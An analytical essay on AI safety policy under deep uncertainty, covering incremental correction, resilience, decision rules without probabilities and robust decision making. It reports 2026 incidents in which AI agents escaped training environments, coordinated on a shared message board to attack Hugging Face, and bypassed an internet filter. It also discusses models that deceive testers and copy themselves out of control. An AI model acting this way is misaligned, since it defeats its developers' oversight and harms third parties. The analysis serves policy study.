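Layered safeguards can provide complete coverage only if every serious harm has to pass through something they control. A nuclear reactor nearly meets this condition for radiation, because an accident harms the public only if radioactive material escapes. A developer cannot list every harm an AI system might do, but it can try to list the ways the system can affect the world, such as network connections, money, machinery and the people who read its answers. A sealed test environment has few of these, and staff can watch them all. Once hundreds of millions of people use a model, harm may come through answers that look ordinary and helpful, and the developer cannot block those without ending the service.

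At least one general safeguard must also keep working when the others fail, and it must work before the damage becomes irreversible. Most reactor accidents develop slowly enough for staff to diagnose the problem and restore cooling, and the IAEA relies on this. Nobody has shown that AI accidents will be similarly slow. For sudden events such as a burst reactor vessel, where independent levels of protection may not be feasible, the IAEA recommends careful choice of materials, regular inspection and extra safety margins. By the same reasoning, if an AI system could do sudden and irreversible harm, its developer would have to rely almost entirely on safeguards applied before release, and delay the release if they were inadequate.

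Even a framework that met all these conditions would not guarantee safety. Each layer could still fail, and nobody can test whether the layers would fail together in circumstances nobody has imagined. In 1996, after nearly forty years of defence in depth in the nuclear industry, the IAEA's advisers accepted that there could be "no guarantee" against conditions worse than those a plant's designers planned for. AI developers have the best chance of complete coverage during testing, when they control nearly everything a model can reach, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards failed during tests in 2026.

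## Can mistakes be corrected step by step?

When layered safeguards fail, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, people have to repair the damage and change what allowed it. Some political scientists have argued that governments handle most hard problems this way, and that they do better when they don't try to foresee everything. If the same is true of AI, a safety framework could start out incomplete and improve with each mistake.

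### Muddling through

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom made the best-known case for small steps in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. Under what Lindblom called the root method, the official would rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy, however drastic, and work out which one achieves the most. Under the branch method, he would aim to keep prices level, allow for a few other goals, and compare a handful of options. The University of Utah's course notes, *"Muddling Through"?*, add that the official settles his values before he studies the policies under the root method, but works out both together under the branch method.

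Lindblom thought nobody knew enough about society to avoid repeated errors in predicting a policy's effects. Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) reprints his four reasons why small steps avoid serious lasting mistakes. Suppose a city wants fewer cars in its centre and raises parking charges by a tenth each year. Earlier rises show roughly what the next one will do. The city needs no forecast of traffic in twenty years, because it can always take another step. Each rise also tests the prediction officials made before it. And if shops start to close, the city can reverse the latest rise within months.

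This method does not require a list of harms. Lindblom's policy-maker expects every step to have some consequences he did not anticipate and would have preferred to avoid. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a note for transport planners, describes Lindblom's later argument that frequent small changes can transform a policy faster than rare large ones. It also notes that officials who know the earlier steps understand a problem in ways outsiders do not. With AI, most of the people who know the earlier steps work for the developers, so a regulator who sees only the latest model lacks much of the experience the method relies on.

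### Anticipation and resilience

Almost thirty years after Lindblom's article, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied similar reasoning to dangerous technologies in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them, with resilience, which he defined as "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest" (quoted in Hidden Cove's essay on the book, *Carrying the Fire*). For example, a government practises anticipation when it bans a drug until its maker proves it safe, while a drug industry that can quickly develop a treatment for a new disease provides resilience.

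Anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is, and what would prevent it without making things worse. In their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky consider this knowledge often impossible to get. Resilience instead requires general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and capable organisations, which people can use to deal with problems they did not foresee. As an example, Wildavsky compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed thousands. Wealth explains only part of the difference, because the Managua earthquake struck directly beneath the city.

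In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) says that Wildavsky preferred anticipation only where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it. An unknown unknown meets neither condition, so on this view resilience is the right strategy for it. But Short thought the general preference for resilience could be dangerous. The natural world, for example, might be approaching a threshold of damage beyond which it could not recover, and trial and error would not help after that. He also pointed out that people discovered many hazards through scientific monitoring, some of which governments had set up in advance. Resilience therefore depends on some anticipation.

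Wildavsky also held that the parts of a system must take risks so that the whole can adapt. If one company tries something and fails, the others can learn from it. This works if the parts are separate enough that most survive when one fails. Companies may not be that separate when many of their products run on the same few AI models, because a shared flaw could harm all of them before any could learn from another's failure.

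### Resilience as an AI policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put resilience at the centre of AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new ability has much effect. They doubt that experts will ever agree about the danger from superintelligence, so they look for policies that would help no matter who is right, such as early warning systems, duties to report harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government.

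Many of the proposed defences work outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email usually cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message, so they can protect against a familiar harm even when nobody listed its cause in advance.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues develop a similar idea. They observe that more people gain access to any given AI capability as it becomes cheaper, so controls on developers will not hold forever. In the meantime, society can find ways to avoid harmful uses, defend against them, and remedy the damage. If criminals clone bank customers' voices, for instance, a government can outlaw this, a bank can ring customers back before it pays out, and an insurer can reimburse those who still lose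 money.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals would help only if their view of AI is right. They favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these prevent a few companies from controlling the technology and let more people build defences. They acknowledge that open release might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that anyone can find about 15,000 models on Hugging Face that users have altered to stop them refusing harmful requests. Open release therefore suits Lindblom's method poorly, because that method relies on being able to correct a bad step.

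In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restrictions on releasing models would gain only a few months, because open models soon match the best closed ones. They wanted governments to use that time to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended systems, and did not expect the transition to be smooth by default. They also admitted that the American government had done little of this work, which requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a few companies may need only an order from the executive. This is a fair explanation of the neglect, but it weakens their case, because a government that cannot build resilience in time may have to choose between restricting AI and accepting the damage.

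### What people need in order to learn from an error

A mistake improves a framework only if people survive it, notice it, trace it to its cause, and correct it before they make the next one. Mistakes in setting parking charges easily meet all these conditions, but mistakes with AI may not.

Taking smaller steps makes each mistake smaller but requires more steps. Suppose developers reach some level of capability in 50 steps, and each step has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster that nobody survives. The chance of a disaster is then 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent. If people learn enough from each step to cut the risk of the next one by 10 percent, the total chance falls to between 9 and 10 percent. Most of the protection in this example comes from what people learn between steps, and a developer who took the same 50 steps without stopping to learn would gain nothing from keeping them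 small.

People also have to find out that something went wrong. LawAI points to two incidents that became known only some time later, one involving RubyGems, a public library of software, in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution argues in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn* (2026) that developers should keep gathering evidence after release, through monitoring and incident reports, because systems may behave differently in tests than in use.

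Tracing a harm to its cause can be harder than noticing it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually establish the cause, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so companies feel less pressure to change and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot that slowly made its users worse at judging evidence would be in the second group, and its developer might never receive a clear signal that anything was wrong.

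Correction may come too late even when everyone agrees on the cause. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together, suggests that before using an AI agent, a company should ask how much is at stake, what access the agent has, and whether anyone could reverse its actions. She recommends starting with low-risk pilots. A company can follow this advice without first listing possible harms, though it has to understand the agent's task well enough to know which actions could be reversed.

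### When the first failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI will eventually make a mistake that nobody survives. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers can gain experience only from systems too weak to overpower humanity. When a developer eventually builds one that is strong enough, the safety methods must work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them, because nobody will be left to correct a failure. Such a system would also have a reason to behave well until it could win, so its earlier good behaviour would prove little. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch. They want governments to stop the development of AI systems this powerful.

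The argument does not require AI to improve suddenly. Even if each model were only slightly better than the last, one of them would be the first that could win. Gradual progress still matters because it could let developers learn more from earlier models. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2022 in reply to an earlier version of the argument. He accepted that there would be a first critical attempt, but argued that people could still learn from experiments and failures beforehand. If deception appears gradually, the first systems to try it should be bad at it, and developers could catch them and study how the behaviour arose.

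Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in minor ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they say, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone gave it control over something important. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers have advantages in solving, such as the ability to examine a model's inner workings.

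This is a good reply to worries about a clumsy system that takes its instructions too literally. It is less convincing about a system that can tell when people are testing it, since such a system would pass the minor tests even if it were unsafe. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make AI a normal technology. Surviving many errors would not show that the next one was survivable too.

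The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how far lessons from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. Engineers who moved from the Thor rocket to the Delta could rely on the same physics. A developer who has trained deception out of a weak model does not know whether the training made the model honest or better at hiding its deception, and the difference might show only in a system whose deception has a real chance of succeeding. Better ways of reading a model's inner workings could reveal the difference in advance. Until they exist, Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong case that trial and error is insufficient, but a weaker case that the first critical attempt is bound to fail.

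People might also learn the wrong lesson from a disaster they survived. At the conference Computer Weekly covered, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that after an AI accident on the scale of Chernobyl, the public would demand that companies shut AI down altogether. He was arguing for acting before such an accident, but his prediction also implies that people may overcorrect after a disaster and lose benefits they could have kept.

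### The pauses of 2026

The second half of 2026 tested whether AI companies can learn from their errors. The breach of Hugging Face in July was survivable, but OpenAI was slow to notice it. The company missed the earlier signs in its own research environment and did not link its agents to the attack until about a week after it ended.

Finding the cause took longer. The investigators published their findings in late August, more than a month after OpenAI had recognised its own part in the attack. If OpenAI had acted on Cotra's first assumption, that a few agents had broken out separately to steal answers, it might have guarded the answers better but left the agents' shared message board alone.

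In August, OpenAI paused training for two weeks before it had the full explanation, then resumed with stricter isolation and monitoring. Anthropic had taken about three months to notice its own earliest breach. In an August 31 post, it reported that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a much wider pause. The Harvard Gazette reported this as a halt to training OpenAI's most advanced models. The pause also covered evaluations and other work in which those models used tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

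So OpenAI had not fully corrected the problem before the next error. The September escape did much less harm than the one in July, though, and OpenAI responded within days instead of months. Lindblom would have expected something like this, with errors continuing but becoming smaller and easier to fix. But two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the public knows about the September escape mainly from OpenAI's own report. The company also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

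The record partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the warnings came from systems that people could still stop. But it counts against their claim that bad behaviour leads to immediate shutdown, because OpenAI had signs of trouble in May and kept going until its agents had attacked another company. If a future system gives only one faint warning before it becomes dangerous, a response as slow as OpenAI's would come too late.

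### How fast do the rules change?

Companies can halt a training run in an afternoon, but passing a law takes much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimated in 2026 that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would double ten times in 40 months. If AI could complete one-hour tasks when a law was proposed, it could complete tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by the time the law entered into force.

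The thousandfold figure illustrates speed and does not describe what happened while the EU debated its law. AI progressed more slowly during most of that time. With a doubling time of seven months, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, growth over 40 months would be about fiftyfold. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, and nobody knows whether the faster rate will last.

A thousandfold increase in task length does not make AI a thousand times as dangerous. The measure is the length of tasks that a model completes about half the time, mostly in software, where a program can check the result. A hospital or power company would need far greater reliability before handing AI work of that length, and Narayanan and Kapoor stress that organisations adopt new abilities slowly. An attacker may accept a method that fails half the time, so the figure is probably a better guide to misuse than to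 ordinary use.

The 40 months also don't fully show how quickly a government can respond. They exclude the years before the proposal and the wait after the Act entered into force before most of its duties applied. But legislators corrected the law while negotiating it, adding rules for general-purpose models that the original proposal had barely considered. Regulators can also issue guidance faster than a parliament can pass a law, and Anthropic revised its policy five times in the first seven months of 2026. Karan Bhatia, who heads government affairs at Google, told the same conference as Russell that regulators and companies should be in constant contact, sharing intelligence about threats and revising the possible rules as they go. That would speed up correction, but it would also give companies more influence over the rules.

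For learning from error, a more useful comparison is between the time needed to understand and fix a failure and the time before a much stronger system arrives. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, developers who need four months for a fix will be applying the lesson to systems that can do tasks twice as long as the failed system could. If they need a year, the tasks will be eight times as long. The lesson may still hold, but someone has to check that it does for the stronger systems.

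### Planning the response in advance

A company can stop a training run on its own, but if a model has already escaped or damaged other people's systems, several organisations have to act together. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that company policies include far too little about how to do this. The policies set out tests, release decisions and limits on use, all meant to prevent harm. Mengesha thinks prevention should remain the priority, but that even safeguards with 99 percent reliability would probably not contain everything. He also thinks that organisations may be unable to learn to coordinate by trial and error if harms are more severe and there is less time to respond.

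One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. It might be harmless, or it might be dormant on a rented server. The developer would have to decide whom to warn, a cloud company might have to shut down its customers' machines, and a government might have to decide whether to tell the public. Each would have to guess what the others were about to do. Mengesha finds no explicit triggers or response plans for such a case in current policies.

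He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts, such as two organisations that each expected the other to cut off a server. Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

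Other dangerous fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale of nuclear incidents lets people in different countries describe an accident in the same terms. These arrangements developed over decades and after real emergencies, and many countries still cannot fully comply with the health regulations. Mengesha takes this as a reason to begin early. A basic registry would need only some scenarios, a few willing organisations, regular exercises and a body to review the plans, so one country or a small group of companies could start it.

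He acknowledges several difficulties. Everyone benefits from a coordinated response, but each company bears the cost of its own preparations, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Companies may want to keep their plans vague to preserve their bargaining power, and rival states may refuse to reveal their weaknesses. Some organisations might file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out. Others might treat filing a plan as sufficient preparation. A company could also press the panel to leave out scenarios that would be expensive to prepare for.

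Mengesha supports the proposal with an experiment on climate cooperation, in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know how much money was needed. He infers that AI companies will also cooperate poorly while they are unsure where the danger lies and how others will respond. A registry would show them how others planned to respond, but they still would not know where the danger lay, so the registry might improve cooperation less than he hopes.

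The registry also depends on somebody thinking of the scenarios, so it has the same problem of an incomplete list. It would help against unlisted harms mainly through preparations that serve many purposes, such as knowing whom to call, who has the authority to shut down a data centre, and how hospitals would work without their software. The panel could test these preparations in exercises that give participants only the symptoms, such as servers failing in three countries, as with the symptom-based procedures at nuclear plants. It could then see whether participants contained the damage before anyone told them the cause.

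## How should one choose when no probabilities can be agreed?

Organisations can rehearse their response to an AI disaster without agreeing on how likely one is. Without that agreement, it is harder for a government to decide how strictly to control AI, because the best policy seems to depend on the probability of a disaster. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, some of which need no probabilities.

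### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose a government has three options. Under light rules, developers may release AI systems with few conditions. Under staged safeguards, they may release a system more widely only after it passes checks at each stage. Under a halt, they must stop building more capable systems. The future may be benign, or AI may do harm that people can correct or harm that nobody can undo. The invented payoffs below measure how much better or worse off society would be than today.

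| Option | Benign | Correctable harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 20 | −200 |
| Staged safeguards | 80 | 60 | −40 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, weighted by probability. If officials give the three futures probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the expected value of light rules is

0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 20 + 0.01 × (−200) = 89.8.

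Staged safeguards come to 77 and a halt to 0, so an official who maximises expected value chooses light rules.

Maximin means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst payoffs are −200 for light rules, −40 for staged safeguards and 0 for a halt, so an official who follows this rule chooses the halt.

Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest regret is as small as possible. An option's regret in a given future is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that future. If AI does irreversible harm, for example, the halt would have been best, so light rules have a regret of 200.

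| Option | Regret if benign | Regret if correctable harm | Regret if irreversible harm | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 40 | 200 | 200 |
| Staged safeguards | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

Staged safeguards have the lowest maximum regret. So three officials who agree on every payoff can still choose three different policies if each follows a different decision rule.

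Officials can agree on which option has the highest expected value without agreeing on exact probabilities. Suppose the benign future is ten times as likely as correctable harm, whatever the probability of irreversible harm. Light rules then have the highest expected value if the probability of irreversible harm is below 1 in 12, or about 8 percent. Staged safeguards do best from there up to about 66 percent, and the halt does best above that. Two officials who put the probability at 1 and 5 percent would both choose light rules, while two who put it at 10 and 50 percent would both choose staged safeguards. Officials need to settle their disagreement only if a threshold lies between their estimates.

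In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) recommends a similar method, breakeven analysis, to regulators who know the range of possible results but not how likely each one is. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth adopting even if the benefits are at the bottom of that range.

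The size of the worst loss also matters. If light rules lost more than 1,480 in the irreversible future, instead of 200, staged safeguards would have the higher expected value even if that future had a 1 percent probability. Anyone who thinks irreversible harm could include human extinction would probably enter a much larger loss than 200, so maximising expected value is not inherently reckless.

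Maximin ranks options only by their worst cases. An official who followed it would choose the halt even if staged safeguards lost only one unit of value in the worst future and gained a million in the others.

Minimax regret favours staged safeguards here because they lose only 40 in the worst future. If they lost more than 100 in that future, their largest regret would exceed the halt's, and the rule would favour the halt. The result can also depend on an option that nobody chooses. Suppose staged safeguards lose 90 in the worst future. Their largest regret is then 90, which is still below the halt's 100. If parliament forbids light rules, the best payoff left in the benign future is 80. The halt's largest regret therefore falls to 80, and the rule favours the halt, although the payoffs of the two remaining options have not changed.

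Officials without probabilities could also treat every future as equally likely, a rule called the principle of insufficient reason. Staged safeguards would then average 33, the halt 0 and light rules −27. Sunstein calls this principle essentially arbitrary, because a lack of evidence is no reason to think the probabilities are equal. The result also depends on how people divide up the futures, even when the evidence about how dangerous AI is stays the same. If somebody split irreversible harm into four kinds with the same payoffs, each of the six futures would get a probability of one sixth, and the halt would have the highest average.

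### When is precaution reasonable?

The precautionary principle has influenced legal systems worldwide. Its weak form says only that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures. The strong form, as Sunstein (2003) describes it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, places the burden of proof on those who create a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. The safety cases that Bengio and colleagues want also place the burden of proof on developers, but they allow an acceptable level of risk.

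The main objection to the strong form is that precautions have risks of their own. Sunstein argues in *The Paralyzing Principle* that every option carries risks, so a government that tried to guard against all of them would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all." If AI were halted, patients might die of diseases it would have helped to cure. The table represents such losses as the 80 or 100 points that a halt gives up in the benign future.

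The table probably also understates the possible loss from a halt. Suppose one country halts, but another carries on and does irreversible harm anyway, so that the halt loses 50 in that future. An official who follows maximin would then choose staged safeguards, whose worst loss is 40. So even someone who cares only about the worst case has to consider what a precaution would lead to.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. He took its conditions from John Rawls, who thought maximin made most sense when nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin secures, and the rejected options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's example of a choice between a gamble that brings either $100 or a bullet and one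 that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you knew nothing about the probabilities, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

On the table's figures, Gardiner's principle supports a halt only if people care little about the benefits AI would bring. It better supports choosing staged safeguards over light rules, because society would give up at most 20 points (in the benign future) and would reduce the worst loss from 200 to 40.

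Gardiner thought his conditions plausibly held for climate change and genetically modified crops. Sunstein disagrees about the costs, since eliminating the worst climate scenarios would probably make energy much more expensive, and strict regulation of modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap food. He also thinks the crop example now looks badly out of date, which is a reason to be less confident that a new technology meets the conditions.

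He adds that when the conditions hold, the advice is close to trivial, since anybody would pay a dollar to remove an uncertain risk of catastrophe. For the more common case, in which precautions are expensive, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions without probabilities. Suppose allowing a technology would bring at best $2 billion a year and at worst a loss of $10 million. Maximin requires a ban, but a ban makes little sense if society can easily bear that loss.

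Maximin is also a poor guide when there are many hazards. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards of known probability. If it spent everything on eliminating one catastrophe, it might have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening.

In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He thinks it can be attractive, however, when the worst cases are very bad and fairly likely, when they are improbable but bad enough to be worth avoiding anyway, when very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, or when regulators have no probabilities at all. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) also defends precautions against catastrophe because people sometimes underestimate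 the expected cost of very large losses, and because politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits. By 2024, Sunstein considered strong protective measures reasonable against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. He accepted that people might end up taking too many precautions.

People seem to face real uncertainty at times, although some economists deny that anyone is ever without probabilities. Milton Friedman thought we could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that the choices of his two Labrador retrievers imply probabilities too, but this does not mean that the dogs never face real uncertainty. His reply fits Knight's view that people constantly act on such numbers without a record to support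 them. But Sunstein also concedes that regulators are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. They can more often say that a risk lies between, for example, 1 and 5 percent, and then the thresholds in the table may be enough.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving bad outcomes extra weight. A person who can say only that the probability of irreversible harm is between 1 and 10 percent may decide as if it were 10, and so favor staged safeguards. Another person may accept 1 percent as the correct figure and still give the worst outcome more weight than an average would. Better evidence could change the first person's choice but might not change the second's, because the second person disagrees with supporters of light rules about how much risk to accept.

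Others doubt that any formula can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about caution better than his principle does. The criticism seems fair, since none of the three rules helps an official who has chosen staged safeguards decide what each stage should involve.

Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic also means that his principle gives no direct protection against a harm nobody has imagined, because people can judge how plausible a disaster is only after somebody has described it. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that several writers on precaution impose some such requirement, which one of them calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". Without it, anybody could stop any project by inventing a disaster.

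### A future that has no column

Every rule so far assumes that one of the three futures in the table will happen. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson give an example, based on Australia in the 1920s, of how this assumption can fail. A conservationist considers releasing a moth to get rid of the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. Her table has one column in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not, but none in which it eats native plants instead. The real moth did destroy the cactus, but other animals that Australians introduced to control pests did much worse.

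One response is to treat all of an action's unforeseen consequences as a single outcome. The economists Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, call this outcome "none of the above" and give it both a probability and a value. The value reflects how the person choosing feels about the unknown, which may frighten one person and excite another.

Karni and Vierø give the example of two medicines. The old one has shown no side effects over years of use, while the new one did better in tests but could have effects that nobody has foreseen. Suppose the old medicine works 70 percent of the time and the new one 80 percent, and that a cure is worth 100 and a failure 0. The new medicine seems better, with an expected value of 80 against 70. Now suppose the patient thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the new one will do something nobody has thought of, which she values at u. Its expected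 value becomes 0.9 × 80 + 0.1u, or 72 + 0.1u. If u is below −20, this is less than 70, and she should take the old medicine. They also describe the opposite reversal, in which a patient who values the unknown above a cure may choose the new medicine when she would otherwise have chosen the old one.

The model shows how a person's attitude to the unknown can affect her choices, but not what that attitude should be. Steele and Stefánsson explain how an observer could infer the attitude from a choice. Suppose a minister thinks that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet would be better in every future she can describe, but still decides against it. If she is consistent, she must expect the futures she cannot describe to be bad enough to outweigh the rest. Her decision can therefore be rational, but someone less worried about those futures could rationally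 decide the opposite.

### Why the new column is hard to fill

Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, objected that her earlier model with Karni gave every unknown outcome the same value. A person may reasonably expect good surprises from AI in radiology and bad ones from AI in warfare. Medicine has had good surprises before, as when researchers testing the drug sildenafil for a different condition noticed the side effect that led to Viagra. The new column therefore needs a separate payoff for each policy, and some payoffs could be positive.

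It is also unclear what the column contains. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can make sense of "all other ways the world might be", because this would require some grasp of the complete set of possibilities. They suggest a more modest "subjective catch-all", which represents the possibilities a person suspects she has left out. Similarly, a commuter can take "some unusual road incident" into account without imagining a flock of birds attacking her bicycle.

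Steele and Stefánsson think people can use ordinary evidence to fill in this column. A policy-maker might give it a negative payoff because the unforeseen effects of major technologies have often disrupted nature and society. But the record is mixed. Their examples include early industrialists who did not know they would change the climate, and the computer scientists of the late 1960s, whose work led to pocket computers that give people access to most of human knowledge. The record also probably understates the worst surprises, because it cannot include a disaster that left nobody alive to record it.

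Decision rules that don't use probabilities do badly with this column. For any policy, including a halt, somebody can suppose an unlisted future worse than everything in the table. A halt might, for example, stop AI from preventing a disaster that nobody has thought of. Maximin and minimax regret both depend on extreme payoffs, which nobody can fill in here.

Expected value does somewhat better, because only the differences between the policies matter. If the unlisted future has a probability of 10 percent and the probabilities of the other three are reduced in proportion, light rules lead staged safeguards by 0.9 × 12.8, or about 11.5 points, across the listed futures. Staged safeguards overtake them if they do more than 115 points better in the unlisted future. If that future has a probability of 20 percent, the threshold falls to about 51 points. An official needs to know only how much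 the choice between the two policies would matter in the unlisted future, and not how good or bad that future would be. Similarly, someone choosing a pension can ignore a meteorite that would kill everyone, because it would make all the investments equally worthless.

The numbers would still be guesses, so it may be more honest to use ranges. Steele and Stefánsson note that Richard Bradley's book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017) allows imprecise attitudes in its account of how people become aware of new possibilities. They think rationality permits such imprecision but doubt that it requires it. With ranges, though, there may be no best option. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* counts one strategy as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every assignment of values that the evidence allows. If staged safeguards might do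 anywhere from 500 points better to 500 points worse than light rules in the unlisted future, neither is better by this test. That may be an accurate account of what we know, but a government still has to choose, even if it chooses to leave the current rules in place.

### What can still guide the choice

People can allow for discoveries they expect to make without knowing what they will be. Steele and Stefánsson argue that if a person expects only to become aware of more possibilities, her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to have later. Suppose a safety team puts the probability of irreversible harm at 5 percent, but thinks that after another year of discoveries it is equally likely to say 8 or 12 percent. It should already say 10 percent. In the table, this would move the choice from light rules to staged safeguards. The argument does not apply if the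 team expects its judgment to get worse, for example because an accident might cause panic.

A team must also decide how to revise its other estimates after a discovery. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a model in which the possibilities a person already knew about keep their relative probabilities. If the benign future was ten times as likely as correctable harm before the discovery, it remains so afterwards. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general rule because the discovery may itself be evidence about the old possibilities. They seem to be right about AI. A team that first learned from the Hugging Face breach that hundreds of agents could work together against their instructions would have good reason to think the benign future less likely relative to the others.

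Discovering one unknown also doesn't always leave fewer unknowns. Karni and Vierø point out that explorers left less of the Earth to discover, while the discovery of DNA's structure raised new questions and may have made people think they knew less than they had thought. Emergent misalignment looks more like the DNA case, since researchers were still working out what it meant more than a year after its discovery. After such a discovery, a safety team should probably give the unlisted column more weight.

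Officials can leave fewer harms unforeseen by testing each policy against many described futures, as robust decision making does. For the harms that remain, they can ask which policy would leave people better able to notice an unexpected harm, stop it and repair the damage. Staged safeguards seem likely to do this better than light rules, because a fault reaches fewer people before somebody can respond. A halt protects even better against surprises from new AI systems, and the government can lift it later, but officials must weigh the value of waiting against the benefits lost in the meantime.

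The case for staged safeguards depends on the stages working against harms that nobody foresaw. If an AI system behaved well at every check and did irreversible harm only after its full release, staged safeguards might lose 200, as light rules do, and their largest regret would be 200, compared with 100 for the halt.

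## How does one plan for many futures at once?

A table with three futures can show that a policy might fail, but it gives little information about which combination of circumstances would make it fail or how to repair it. Robust decision making (RDM) is a method for finding out both. It grew out of work at RAND in the early 1990s, when, as Lempert and Popper recall, they were separately studying climate change and the move of eastern Europe's communist countries to market economies, both of which involved deep uncertainty.

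Analysts usually start with a forecast and look for the policy that would do best if the forecast were right. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) argues that this works well when the forecast is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise people may argue about the forecast and decide nothing, or trust it and choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. In Robust Decision Making (RDM), analysts work "backward" by starting with a policy, often the one already in force, and looking for the futures in which it fails.

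### The method step by step

The people involved in the decision first settle what the analysis will include. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sorts this into four groups: the available actions, the uncertainties that decision-makers cannot control, the measures for judging results, and the relationships that connect the other three. The parties don't have to share one measure, so a trade union and a software company can each score the same results by their own standards.

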